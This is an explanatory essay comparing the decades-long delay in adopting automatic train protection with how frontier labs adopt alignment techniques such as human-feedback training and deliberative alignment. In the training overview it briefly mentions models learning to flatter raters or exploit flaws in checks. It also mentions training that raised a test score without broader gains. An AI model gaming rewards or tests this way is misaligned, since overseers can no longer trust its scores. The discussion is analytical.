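# Why known safety techniques go unadopted: automatic train protection and what it predicts for AI alignment methods

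## Automatic train protection, alignment techniques and what it means to adopt them

Automatic train protection (ATP) is equipment that monitors a train's speed and the signals ahead of it, and applies the brakes if the driver fails to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, made its first recommendation on automatic train control in October 1970. In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), which regulates American railways, announced that positive train control (PTC), the US form of ATP, was in operation on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it. The NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents it had investigated between 1969 and 2019 that PTC could have prevented.

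Alignment techniques are safety methods for training or auditing an AI model so that it pursues what its developers and users intend. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, use some of these techniques on every model, use others in part and leave others unused. Railways also knew about automatic train protection for a long time without installing it. That delay is well documented, and we can ask whether each of its causes also operates at the labs.

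### The 1970 recommendation

The fifty-year figure needs some care. On August 20, 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, on a single-track branch line with no automatic signals, where crews worked to written orders. One train had orders to pull into a siding and let the other pass, but its driver stayed on the main track at close to 30 miles per hour, and four people died. The NTSB's *Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970) recommended only that the railroad regulator "study the feasibility of requiring a form of automatic train control" at places where passenger trains have to meet, and only if Congress gave the regulator more authority.

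In *PTC's 50th Anniversary?*, Schanoes, a retired operations manager at the New York commuter railroad Metro-North, sharply points out that this was a request for a study, not for PTC. Schanoes notes that the regulator did the research and replied that the cost and the amount of equipment ruled the idea out for the time being. The NTSB then closed the file as "acceptable action". Satellite positioning, which most American PTC systems use, only became readily available to civilians in the 1990s.

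Schanoes is right about the wording, and right that nobody could have bought modern PTC in 1970, but simpler equipment had been running for decades. In 1971 the NTSB went further and asked for continuous automatic speed control on all passenger trains, which was not new. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a 2018 briefing for Congress, reports that federal regulators ordered 49 railroads to install automatic stop or control devices in 1922, and that such devices covered more than 14,100 miles of track by 1947. The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Full PTC coverage came 98 years after the 1922 order, 50 years after the Darien report and 12 years after the law that made PTC compulsory.

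### Signals, blocks and a driver's mistake

Steel wheels on steel rails grip poorly, so trains stop slowly. A large freight train can need several miles to stop, far more than its driver can see. Railways therefore divide the track into sections, called blocks, and normally let only one train into a block at a time. A signal at the entrance to each block shows whether a train may enter. The signal before a red one shows a caution, so that the driver has room to stop.

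Signalling systems usually detect whether a block is empty with a track circuit. Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* describes how a current runs from one rail to the other through a relay, an electrically operated switch. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails directly, the current bypasses the relay, and the signal behind the train turns red. A broken wire has the same effect. Engineers design signalling to fail to a safe state like this, so faulty components often leave signals at red and delay trains, according to Network Rail's *Signals explained* (2018). Interlocking ties the signals to the points (the movable rails at junctions) so that a signaller cannot clear two conflicting routes at once. About 40% of the North American network has no signals, and crews there depend on a dispatcher's permission.

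All this protects well against a signaller's mistake but much less against a driver's. A driver who overlooks the caution, or sees it and is then distracted, may be going too fast to stop at the red signal. Railways call running past it a signal passed at danger. Usually nothing is in the way, but if another train is standing in the block or crossing the junction, the trains collide.

Any one driver passes a signal at danger very rarely, and never intentionally, but across a whole railway it is routine. British drivers passed 291 signals at danger in 2014, or 0.82 per million train miles, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015). A few of these errors kill people. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, counted the fatal collisions and derailments in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland from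 1990 to 2010. Of the 167 with a known cause, 61 began with a signal passed at danger and 23 with a train going too fast, so half began with the kinds of driver error that ATP guards against.

### What ATP measures, computes and does

The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) describes the method used in the European Train Control System (ETCS), and is a good guide to full ATP in general. The onboard computer measures the train's position, speed and acceleration. It receives the next place where the train must stop or slow down, and the slopes on the way there, by radio or from equipment on the track. It also stores data on how well the train brakes and fixed values such as the driver's reaction time.

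From these the computer works backwards from the stopping point. A train moving at speed v with a steady deceleration a needs a distance s to stop:

s = v² / 2a

At 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, that comes to 1,000 metres. On a downhill slope of 1 in 100, gravity takes away about 0.1 of the deceleration and the distance grows to roughly 1,140 metres. Every second that the brakes take to bite adds up to another 40. The real calculation lets the deceleration vary with the train's speed v and its location d:

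A_safe(v, d) = A_brake_safe(v) + A_gradient(d)

The first term on the right is the braking that the train will reliably deliver, and the second is the effect of the slope, which can help or hinder braking. Engineers make the first term deliberately pessimistic by taking the train's nominal braking and reducing it to allow for variation in brake performance on dry rails, then reducing it again for wet rails. Plotting speed against distance gives a series of connected arcs ending at the stopping point.

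The computer repeats the braking calculation several times a second, using worst-case assumptions. It assumes that the train is moving faster than its instruments show and that any acceleration continues until the brakes take effect. The result is a point on the track beyond which the computer takes over braking from the driver.

The driver gets several chances to slow the train before the computer applies the emergency brake. The cab display first shows when to start braking, then shows a permitted speed that falls as the train nears the stopping point. If the train exceeds that speed, a warning sounds. Some trains then apply the ordinary service brake automatically, because emergency braking is hard on the train and track. If the train still reaches the last point from which it can stop safely, the computer applies the emergency brake.

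Most importantly, ATP intervenes before the train reaches a red signal. The European Railway Agency compares ATP to a parachute, and says a system that reacts only as the train passes the signal is like a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

Several kinds of equipment go under similar names:

- A warning system sounds an alert in the cab and brakes the train only if the driver fails to acknowledge it, so a driver who acknowledges it and keeps going has no protection.
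- The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), the cheaper British system, brakes a train that approaches selected signals or speed restrictions too fast, or passes one of those signals at red, but does not supervise it in between.
- Full ATP supervises speed and distance continuously, as described above.
- PTC is the American form, which federal law defines by what it must prevent (collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, entry into work zones and movement through a switch left in the wrong position), leaving the technology to the railroads.
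- ETCS is the European standard form of full ATP, with common specifications in place of each country's own system.

The gap between the second and third of these can be smaller than it sounds. A British minister told Parliament that the industry expected TPWS to deal with over 80% of the risk that ATP could prevent (Hansard, 2002).

### How a frontier model is trained, and where a technique could go in

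An AI model is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers and users intend. This is difficult to achieve because a frontier model's behaviour comes from training rather than being written line by line. The model is a neural network, a program that depends on a vast number of numerical settings, and training determines their values.

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing, and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, the lab shapes this predictor into something people can use. It first trains the model on examples of good answers, then has it attempt tasks. Human raters, other models or automatic checks score the attempts, and the lab adjusts the model's settings to favour what scored well. Afterwards the lab tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, decides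 whether to release it, and usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests, risks and safeguards. Staff may already be using the model internally by then.

Much of the trouble comes from scores, because a model trained to score well may learn to flatter the rater or exploit a flaw in the check, which the developers did not want. Developers can apply alignment techniques when they choose the pre-training text, when they choose the examples and scores for post-training, or when they audit the finished model before anyone relies on it. They can also keep auditing the model's behaviour once it is in use.

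The comparison between automatic train protection (ATP) and alignment techniques is imperfect. ATP overrides the driver without trying to change him, and it relies on physics that engineers understand. Most alignment techniques try to change the model itself, and there is no equivalent of a train's braking curve for calculating a model's intentions.

### The stages of adoption

People who say an industry "has" a safety technique may mean anything from a published paper to equipment in daily service, so it helps to separate six stages of adoption. The table applies these stages to PTC and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer.

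| Stage | PTC in the United States | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Development of radio-based train control begins in 1983 | Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind publish the method in 2017 |
| Shown to work | Early systems succeed technically, but only on lines with signals | Works on video games and simulated robots in 2017, and on text summaries by 2020 |
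| Piloted | Individual railroads develop and run precursors before 2008 | OpenAI offers customers trial versions of models trained this way in 2021 |
| Promised or mandated | Congress mandates it in October 2008 | No mandate |
| Installed | By June 2018, working equipment on 93% of freight and 73% of passenger locomotives | OpenAI makes such models its default for customers in January 2022 |
| In routine use | All required routes by December 2020 | Standard at the leading labs by about 2023 |

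For safety purposes, adoption means the last stage, routine use on the systems that carry the risk. The stage before it can look similar. In June 2018, nearly three-quarters of passenger locomotives had working PTC, but the system was operating on only 2% of the passenger network that needed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. A single sequence of stages also doesn't fit every country, because a country can adopt one form of train protection and not another. By 2003 Britain had TPWS at around 13,000 signals, 42% of the total, but as late as 2009 only 4.2% of track in the United Kingdom had full ATP.

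Training models on human feedback went from a research paper to routine use in about six years without any law requiring it, so not every alignment technique is adopted slowly. It also made models much more pleasant to use, which gave labs a commercial reason to adopt it.

"Installed" means something different in the two industries. A railroad can equip a locomotive once and run it that way for years, but a lab has to apply a technique again to each new model and can drop it from the next one without removing anything. An alignment technique can therefore easily move back down the ladder. A model may also carry risk while only the lab's own staff are using it, so a technique applied only to public releases has not reached the top.

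### Dates and the question they raise

The main dates for the two countries are these, the British ones from Evans and Hansard and the American ones from the federal agencies and the Congressional Research Service:

- 1970: The NTSB recommends a study of automatic train control.
- 1990: The NTSB puts automatic train control on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements.
- 1995: Britain's transport minister decides against ATP across the network.
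- 1999: British regulations require ATP where reasonably practicable, and TPWS otherwise.
- 2003: Britain completes the installation of TPWS.
- 2008: Congress requires PTC by the end of 2015.
- 2015: Congress moves the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that qualify.
- 2020: PTC is in operation on every required mile.

Some causes of the delays between these dates were specific to railways. American railroads struggled to find radio spectrum in cities, for example, and it is hard to think of a counterpart in the training of a language model. Other causes, such as the demand that a safety measure justify its cost, could delay a technique in any industry. The question is which of the causes that delayed train protection also operate at frontier labs.

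## The cost-benefit test that train protection failed

Cost is the easiest of these causes to trace, because the people who refused ATP in Britain published their reasons. A public inquiry recommended the system in 1989, and the government promised to fund it. In 1995 a minister turned it down because its costs far outweighed its benefits.

### From Clapham Junction to the refusal

On the morning of 12 December 1988 a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in south London, then hit a third. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. The signal behind the stationary train had never turned red, so the driver had not missed a signal. The fault came from an old wire that a technician had left in place during signalling work two weeks earlier, which later fed current past a track circuit.

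Automatic train protection (ATP) would not have prevented the Clapham Junction crash, because it takes its information from the signalling and would have passed on the same false message. Hidden (1989) acknowledged this in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident*, the report of the public inquiry, but still recommended installing ATP on a large part of the network within five years of British Rail, the state-owned operator, choosing a design.

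In November 1988, a month before the crash, British Rail's executive agreed to a ten-year, £140 million programme to install ATP on only the busier lines, which carried about 80% of passenger miles. Until then, British Rail's managers had thought that the safety benefits could not justify the money. The chief railway inspector had written in 1986 that some form of ATP would have to come, and in January 1988 British Rail's director of operations, Maurice Holmes, had warned a colleague that he did not want it to take a major disaster to make the railway invest in modern safety aids.

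Managers had made one rough attempt to work out whether ATP was worth the money. From the accidents of 1970 to 1986, they estimated that it would have saved £6 million to £10 million a year, counting each death at £500,000, the Department of Transport's figure for roads. This fell short of the 7% return that the department then required, and British Rail took the calculation no further. Hidden criticised British Rail for setting the annual savings against ten years of installation costs instead of adding up the benefits over the life of the equipment, and for assuming without good reason that a road death and a rail death cost society the same. His inquiry called for ATP and also asked the railway and the department for a thorough study of how they appraised safety spending, but ATP later failed the cost-benefit test.

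Hidden also worried about delay. After a collision at Harrow killed more than 110 people in 1952, British Rail had announced that it would widely introduce a warning system for drivers, and it had still not finished doing so. He feared that "the urgency may be lost" if no serious accident that ATP could have prevented happened before 1991, when British Rail planned to choose a design.

According to Hansard (1989), the record of debates in Parliament, the transport secretary Cecil Parkinson promised that "finance will not stand in the way of the implementation of the report". British Rail then set up two pilots with different equipment, on the Great Western main line and the Chiltern line. By 1994 both pilots had shown that ATP was technically viable, and the railway had a much better idea of its cost.

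By then the government had decided to privatise the railway. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) reports that the British Rail board blamed the slow progress on tight finances and uncertainty about the future. In 1995 the safety director of Railtrack, the company that took over the tracks, told the chief inspector that there was no legal basis for providing ATP if it was not "reasonably practicable". Privatisation helps explain the delay, but it explains the refusal less well because the independent Health and Safety Commission checked British Rail's appraisal and agreed with its conclusion.

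The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, announced the decision in a written answer on 30 March 1995 (Hansard, 1995). He said that British Rail and Railtrack had advised against fitting ATP across the network because the costs "far outweigh the benefits". The accidents that ATP would prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, and the commission thought that other safety spending would save more lives for the money. New high-speed lines would still have ATP, engineers would consider it in major resignalling schemes, and the two pilots would stay in service. Railtrack would also look at cheaper devices. One, a reminder to stop drivers from setting off against a red signal, might deliver up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. Another would brake trains that approached a red signal too fast, as TPWS later did.

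### Three systems and their benefit-cost ratios

The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of a measure's benefits divided by the present value of its costs. The present value of a sum B that arrives in t years, at a discount rate r, is:

B / (1 + r)^t

Discounting makes later money count for less. At 8%, the rate British Rail used, a £1 million benefit twenty years away counts as about £215,000 today, compared with about £554,000 at 3%. This matters for safety equipment because a railway pays for most of it at the start and gets the benefits over decades.

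The benefits of fewer crashes are less damage and disruption, which already have a price, and fewer deaths and injuries, which officials convert into money using the value of preventing a fatality. This value usually comes from research into what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, so it is not a price on any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay £8 for a measure that will save, on average, one of them, the value is £800,000. British Rail counted a serious injury as a tenth of a death and a slight one as a two-hundredth.

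Evans compiled the cost-benefit figures for three train protection systems, taking those for British ATP from an earlier review of the decision to reject it and the American ones from the federal regulator.

| | British ATP | British TPWS | US PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 1994 | 2002 | About 2009 |
| Period | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Discount rate | 8% | None | 3% |
| Value of preventing a fatality | £0.784m | £1.25m | $6.0m |
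| Deaths and injuries prevented | £25m | £59m | $473m |
| Damage and disruption prevented | £32m | £40m | $201m |
| Total safety benefits | £57m | £99m | $674m |
| Costs | £482m | £550m | $13,205m |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Outcome | Refused | Installed | Installed |

All three systems failed the test badly, but two went ahead anyway. PTC had the worst benefit-cost ratio of the three, and Congress made it compulsory. A poor ratio can therefore delay a safety technique for years, but only until someone with the power to overrule it does so.

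The ratios are not strictly comparable, since the analysts used different discount rates and put different values on a life. The value of a life alone can change a ratio substantially. Hansard (2002) records that the Health and Safety Executive, the commission's operating arm, used £2.65 million per death when it appraised TPWS. Using that figure instead of £1.25 million in Evans's calculation raises the ratio for TPWS from 0.18 to about 0.30, which is still far too low to pass.

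### What a saved life would have had to be worth

Another way to look at the British refusal is to ask what value of life would have reversed it. Casualty benefits of £25 million, at £0.784 million per life, come to about 32 deaths prevented over the twenty years, with injuries counted as fractions of a death and later deaths discounted:

25 / 0.784 ≈ 32

ATP would also have saved £32 million in damage and disruption (that the two numbers match is a coincidence). The other £450 million of its cost would have to be justified by the lives:

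(482 − 32) / 32 ≈ £14 million per life

ATP would have broken even only if a life were valued at about 18 times the official figure. The break-even value of a life was about £11 million for TPWS, nearly nine times the value that Evans used, and about $165 million for PTC, more than 27 times the American value.

Changing one assumption is unlikely to close a gap this large. Evans notes that the 8% discount rate was high, and a lower one would favour ATP. But even with no discounting, and with benefits spread evenly over the twenty years, the benefits only roughly double to £116 million. The cost rises to £759 million, British Rail's undiscounted estimate (Hansard, 1996), so the benefit-cost ratio is still only about 0.15. Evans also thinks, with hindsight, that the 1994 cost estimate was too low.

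ATP would have been better value if fitted only on the busiest lines. In July 1995 an opposition MP, Michael Meacher, argued that ATP on the busiest 30% of the network would have covered 80% of passenger miles and saved dozens of lives in the previous five years (Hansard 1995). The minister replied that his figures were wrong. "Dozens" does look high, because Evans's figures imply about three lives a year across the whole network, or sixteen in five years. Still, if 30% of the network brought 80% of the benefits for 30% of the cost, the ratio of benefits to costs would rise from 0.12 to 0.32. In practice the saving would be smaller, because many trains run on both busy and quiet lines and would need the onboard equipment anyway.

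A death on the railway might also deserve a higher value than one on the road, but to justify ATP the value had to be 18 times as high. Savage (1993), in *The Price of Saving Lives*, defended a higher value for rail because people particularly fear disasters that kill many at once and dangers they can't escape by their own skill, and because public spending should respect what the public wants. Even so, he thought railway managers could reasonably object to a safety measure that implied more than twice the road value. Later surveys also weakened the case for a higher rail value. Evans reports that people in Britain valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally, even just after a very serious train collision in 1999, and the official rail figure is now the same as the road one.

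British Rail did not hold its other safety spending to this standard. Savage cites an internal analysis of 250 safety projects that the railway approved for the year to March 1992. About 20% of them cost more than £100 million per life saved, compared with £14 million for ATP. Because ATP was a very large single item that needed a minister's approval, it probably faced a test that smaller projects escaped.

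The early estimates were more favourable to ATP. Spread evenly, the benefits in the 1994 appraisal come to about £5.8 million a year, just below the £6 million to £10 million that British Rail had guessed in 1988. The estimated cost changed much more, rising from £140 million to £482 million, partly because the first figure covered only the busier lines. Even on the 1988 numbers, with a 7% discount rate and no allowance for maintenance, ATP would have recovered only 45% to 75% of its cost over twenty years. The pilot schemes showed that the equipment worked, but also that it was poor value.

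### The accidents that the appraisal left out

British Rail's 1994 cost-benefit analysis left out the worst accidents that ATP might prevent. According to British Rail's explanation, quoted by Riddington and colleagues, the deadliest preventable accident it had analysed killed seven people, at Paisley in 1979. Its managers could easily imagine one that killed ten times as many, but saw no ready way to quantify it. After two serious crashes on the line west of London's Paddington station, the omission looked like a grave mistake.

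Leaving catastrophic crashes out of the analysis made ATP look worse than it was, but including them would not have made it pass the cost-benefit test across the whole network. Suppose that, without ATP, a crash killing 70 people would happen once every ten years. Preventing those crashes would save an average of seven lives a year, worth about £54 million at the official value and the 8% discount rate, and would raise the ratio of benefits to costs from 0.12 to 0.23. To bring the ratio up to 1, catastrophes would have to add about 55 deaths a year.

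The answer could be different on a busy line. Riddington and colleagues tested the route from Paddington to Didcot in a study that grew out of work for the public inquiry into train protection after the two crashes. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the same situation many times with different random numbers to show the range of possible outcomes.

Each run covered the life of the equipment, 25 years in the central case. The computer first drew the number of accidents in each year at random. In the central case the line had 10.68 signals passed at danger a year, and 3.8% of these led to an accident, which makes about 0.4 accidents a year. It then drew the severity of each accident from a distribution based on 480 accidents. In 400 of them almost nobody was hurt. Only three did harm equal to ten deaths or more, but these three account for nearly 30% of all the harm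 in the distribution. Finally the computer valued the harm that ATP would have prevented, subtracted the cost of ATP and recorded the result. It did this 1,000 times for each set of assumptions. Four of the ten sets show the pattern:

| Discount rate | Value of a life | Runs in which benefits exceed costs | Mean result | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | £1.0m | 9.9% | −£6.36m | −£8.68m |
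| 8% | £2.5m | 21.9% | −£2.25m | −£7.44m |
| 3% (central case) | £2.5m | 47.9% | +£10.83m | −£0.63m |
| 3% | £3.3m | 61.1% | +£25.22m | +£6.95m |

In the central case, ATP makes a small loss by the median and a large gain by the mean. In most runs the line has a few minor accidents and ATP does not quite pay for itself. Fewer than one run in ten has a crash that does harm equal to ten or more deaths, and preventing it is worth a great deal. These runs raise the mean but hardly move the median, which is the middle result. For example, if nine runs each lose £1 million and the tenth gains £109 million, the median is a loss of £1 million and the mean is a gain of £10 million.

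The mean is the better guide for a government, which bears the consequences on every line and over many decades and so eventually faces the rare disasters. Riddington and colleagues suggest that decision-makers also look at the share of runs in which benefits exceed costs. That share shows the uncertainty well, but it counts a run that gains £1 million the same as one that gains £100 million, so it can hide the main reason for buying protection against disasters.

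The simulation is weaker as evidence that the 1995 decision was wrong. The first row of the table includes catastrophes, and ATP still loses money on average. The result turns positive only when the researchers also lower the discount rate, raise the value of a life and make several smaller changes, such as assuming more signals passed at danger and faster growth in traffic. They had reasons for each choice. A real discount rate of 3% was closer to what safe investments paid at the time, and £2.5 million was within the range of published estimates for the value of a life. But together these choices changed the result more than including catastrophes did. Paddington to Didcot was also a single busy route, and a positive result there is consistent with Mawhinney's statement that ATP might be justified on parts of the network.

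### Gross disproportion and preventable accidents

British law sets a stricter test than a ratio of 1. Employers, including railways, must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts interpret this phrase using a 1949 judgment on a coal miner's death, in which the judge weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer could decline a precaution only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A railway can't refuse a safety measure just because it costs somewhat more than it is worth.

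Evans argues that requiring gross disproportion made sense in 1949 but makes less sense now. The miner's widow received £984, about £27,000 in 2009 money, and the judge had no official value of life to use. By 2009 the official value was £1.59 million, about sixty times as much. Requiring gross disproportion on top of that may count the same caution twice. The British rail regulator disagrees, arguing that Parliament would have chosen different words if it had wanted a different test. Nobody has said exactly how large the disproportion has to be, and Evans thinks this uncertainty leads cautious managers and lawyers to approve measures with benefit-cost ratios well below 1.

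The costs of ATP were about eight and a half times its benefits, and even under this stricter test the Health and Safety Executive concluded that fitting it across the network was not reasonably practicable. TPWS might have failed the test too, since its costs were more than five times its benefits. The government avoided the question by passing regulations that specifically required TPWS, so the railways no longer had to decide whether it was reasonable.

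Many people in the railways would reject the whole calculation because they think a railway should adopt any measure that can eliminate a known risk. Evans takes this argument seriously and attributes its strong appeal to the fact that train passengers are innocent and have no control over the danger, and that after a crash people blame whoever decided against the equipment that would have prevented it. But the argument leaves out the size of the risk and the cost of the measure. The £482 million for ATP could have saved about 615 lives if spent on measures that cost £0.784 million per life saved, compared with about 32 for ATP itself.

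That comparison depends on finding enough such measures and paying for them. Refusing ATP did not in itself send £482 million to dangerous road junctions, and the railway's record of spending over £100 million per life on some projects suggests that nobody was allocating money that carefully. The refusal was easiest to defend where it came with a cheaper alternative, and Mawhinney did ask Railtrack to find one. Some people also worried that expensive safety measures would raise fares and push passengers onto the roads, where they are more likely to die. Evans and a colleague examined this for a system like ATP and found that the overall effect on safety would be small.

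### The same sum for an alignment technique

A frontier lab that is deciding whether to use an alignment technique faces a similar choice. The technique has a cost C, in computing, staff time and delay. It lowers the probability of some serious harm, and the harm would cause a loss L. The benefit is the fall in probability multiplied by the loss, so the technique pays for itself when:

fall in probability > C / L

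The answer depends on whose loss we count. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a safety technique costs $50 million. If the harm it is meant to prevent occurs, the lab loses $5 billion in revenue, legal costs and repairs, and society as a whole loses $500 billion.

| | Counting only the lab's loss | Counting society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the technique | $50 million | $50 million |
| Loss if the harm occurs | $5 billion | $500 billion |
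| Fall in probability at which the technique pays | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Benefit-cost ratio if the probability falls by 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

If the technique lowers the probability by 1 in 1,000, the lab gets back a tenth of what it spends, while society gets back ten times what the lab spends. A manager who looked only at the lab's figures would see a ratio much like the one that led to ATP's rejection and might reject the technique too, though in this case that would be the wrong decision for everyone else.

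Two different refusals can therefore look the same from inside the company. If the technique lowers the probability by less than 1 in 10,000, it fails society's test, and on these figures the lab is right not to use it. Researchers could still make it cheaper or more effective, as British engineers did when they turned to a simpler system. If the reduction is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the technique passes society's test and fails only the lab's. A cheaper technique would help here too, but so would making the lab bear more of the loss, for example through legal liability, or requiring the technique by law.

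The British refusal of ATP was of the first kind. The appraisal valued passengers' lives as the public did, so it was already a cost-benefit calculation for society, at least on the official values, and ATP still failed. A railway that ignored deaths and injuries and counted only damage and disruption would have reached a ratio of about 0.07 instead of 0.12. The railway's interest was fairly close to the public's because a train crash wrecks the railway's own trains and track. A harmful AI model could do most of its damage to people unconnected with the lab. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, which limits the lab's loss but not society's. The gap between the developer's calculation and society's could therefore be much wider for AI than it was for trains.

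The technique is not always worth its cost to society, though, because delaying a useful model also costs the people who would have used it. If the delay in the example cost users $200 million, the total cost to society would rise to $250 million, and the technique would have to lower the probability by 1 in 2,000 to be worth adopting, five times as much as before.

A technique that guards against a rare disaster will look like a waste of money in most years and at most labs, because usually nothing terrible happens. A lab that judges the technique by its own experience will tend to undervalue it, since most of the value lies in the few cases the lab hasn't seen. Railways could at least estimate the probability of an accident from decades of records of drivers passing red signals. Labs have no comparable record for the worst harms, so for now they can measure a technique's cost better than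 its benefit.

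## Which alignment techniques frontier labs use, and what they cost

Labs' published accounts of their training show that they have used several alignment techniques in released models, and sometimes show what those techniques cost. Most of the known costs are small. Cost is therefore a weaker reason for delay at the labs than it was on the railways, at least for the techniques that labs have chosen to write about.

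### The adoption record

The alignment tax is the money, computing and engineering effort a technique requires, plus any delay or loss of capability it causes. The lag in the table is the time from the first detailed publication of a technique to its first reported use in a released model, so it is negative when the lab used the technique before describing it.

| Technique | What it does | First published | First reported release | Labs | Lag in months | Alignment tax |
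|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Steers a model towards answers that people prefer | June 2017 | InstructGPT, OpenAI's default from January 2022 | Standard at the leading labs | 55 | Under 2% of pre-training compute, some lost capability |
| Documents about a constitution | Train a model on text about how it should behave and why | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic | −5 | Mostly work on the quality of the text |
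| Deliberative alignment | Teaches a model written safety rules and how to reason about them | December 2024 | o1, December 2024 | OpenAI | 0 | Low, with no need for human-written answers |
| Alignment audit before release | Tests a new model for many kinds of misaligned behaviour | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | 0 | Staff time and possible delay |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for a bad habit during training so that it does not become general | October 2025 | – | – | – | One added instruction per training example |
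| Alignment data in pre-training | Adds text about well-behaved AI systems | Early 2026 | – | – | – | About 1% more text, 2 to 4 points of capability |
| Debate and iterated amplification | Help people judge work that they could not judge alone | 2018 | – | – | – | A different way of training |
| Scientist AI | Explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 2025 | – | – | – | A new design, trained from scratch |

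A dash means the papers introducing the technique describe an experiment or proposal, not a product. Labs disclose only part of how they train their models, so some of these techniques may already be in products.

Labs often use their own techniques before publishing them. OpenAI (2024) mentioned deliberative alignment in the o1 system card on 5 December 2024, fifteen days before it published the method. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on documents about its constitution more than five months before *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described the technique in detail.

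Only human-feedback training had a long lag between publication and adoption, and that lag overstates how slowly OpenAI adopted it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) appeared three years before OpenAI began selling access to a large language model, GPT-3, in June 2020. OpenAI made the version trained on human feedback the default 19 months later.

The record leaves out techniques that labs tried and rejected. When Britain refused ATP, a minister had to explain why to Parliament, but labs don't have to tell anyone when they reject a technique. Kutasov and colleagues do report one method that Anthropic dropped, which was training Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ethical dilemmas that closely resembled one of its own tests. Scores on that test improved, but broader measures of behaviour did not, and Anthropic used other methods from Opus 4.5 onwards.

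### Human-feedback training, step by step

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is often different from doing what the user asks. When a user asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story:

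1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set contained about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as the contractors would.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored its answers, and the training process adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

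The reward model has to turn rankings into numbers. If it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. The fit can't be perfect because people disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

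### Why human feedback spread so fast

Human feedback made the product much better for very little money. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this gain is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 130 times.

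Alignment training took far less compute than pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback took 60, or about 1.6% of that, and training the model to imitate contractors' answers took another 4.9. Human labour can also be cheap. In the 2017 experiments, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

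A lab that cared only about profit would have paid for this technique. Automatic train protection (ATP) had no such commercial appeal, because passengers don't notice it on an ordinary day.

The benefits of human feedback were largely ones that customers wanted. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text (21% against 41%), and it produced about 25% less toxic text when the prompt asked it to be respectful. But it usually followed users' instructions even when that could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. The quick spread of human feedback is therefore weak evidence that labs would adopt a technique that prevents a rare disaster but doesn't benefit customers.

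### Teaching a model the rules

Human feedback shows a model which answers people liked but not the rules behind their choices. Anthropic took a step towards written rules in 2022 with constitutional AI, in which an AI model judges answers against a list of principles and its judgements replace or supplement those of people. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out a gap in this approach: the model in training sees only the resulting judgements, never the principles. Deliberative alignment teaches it the principles directly:

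1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, to be helpful. It uses no safety data at this stage.
2. The researchers give the model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and record its reasoning and its answer. A second model that can see the policy filters out poor examples.
3. They delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on what remains. The model then has to recall the policy for itself.
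4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policies scores new answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends an encoded request for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes it, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

Deliberative alignment saves labour because people have to write the policies but not thousands of model answers. It also improved the product, since o1 refused more harmful requests than GPT-4o and fewer harmless ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes both deliberative alignment and constitutional AI as common at frontier labs, but the papers it cites for the two methods come from the labs that invented them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

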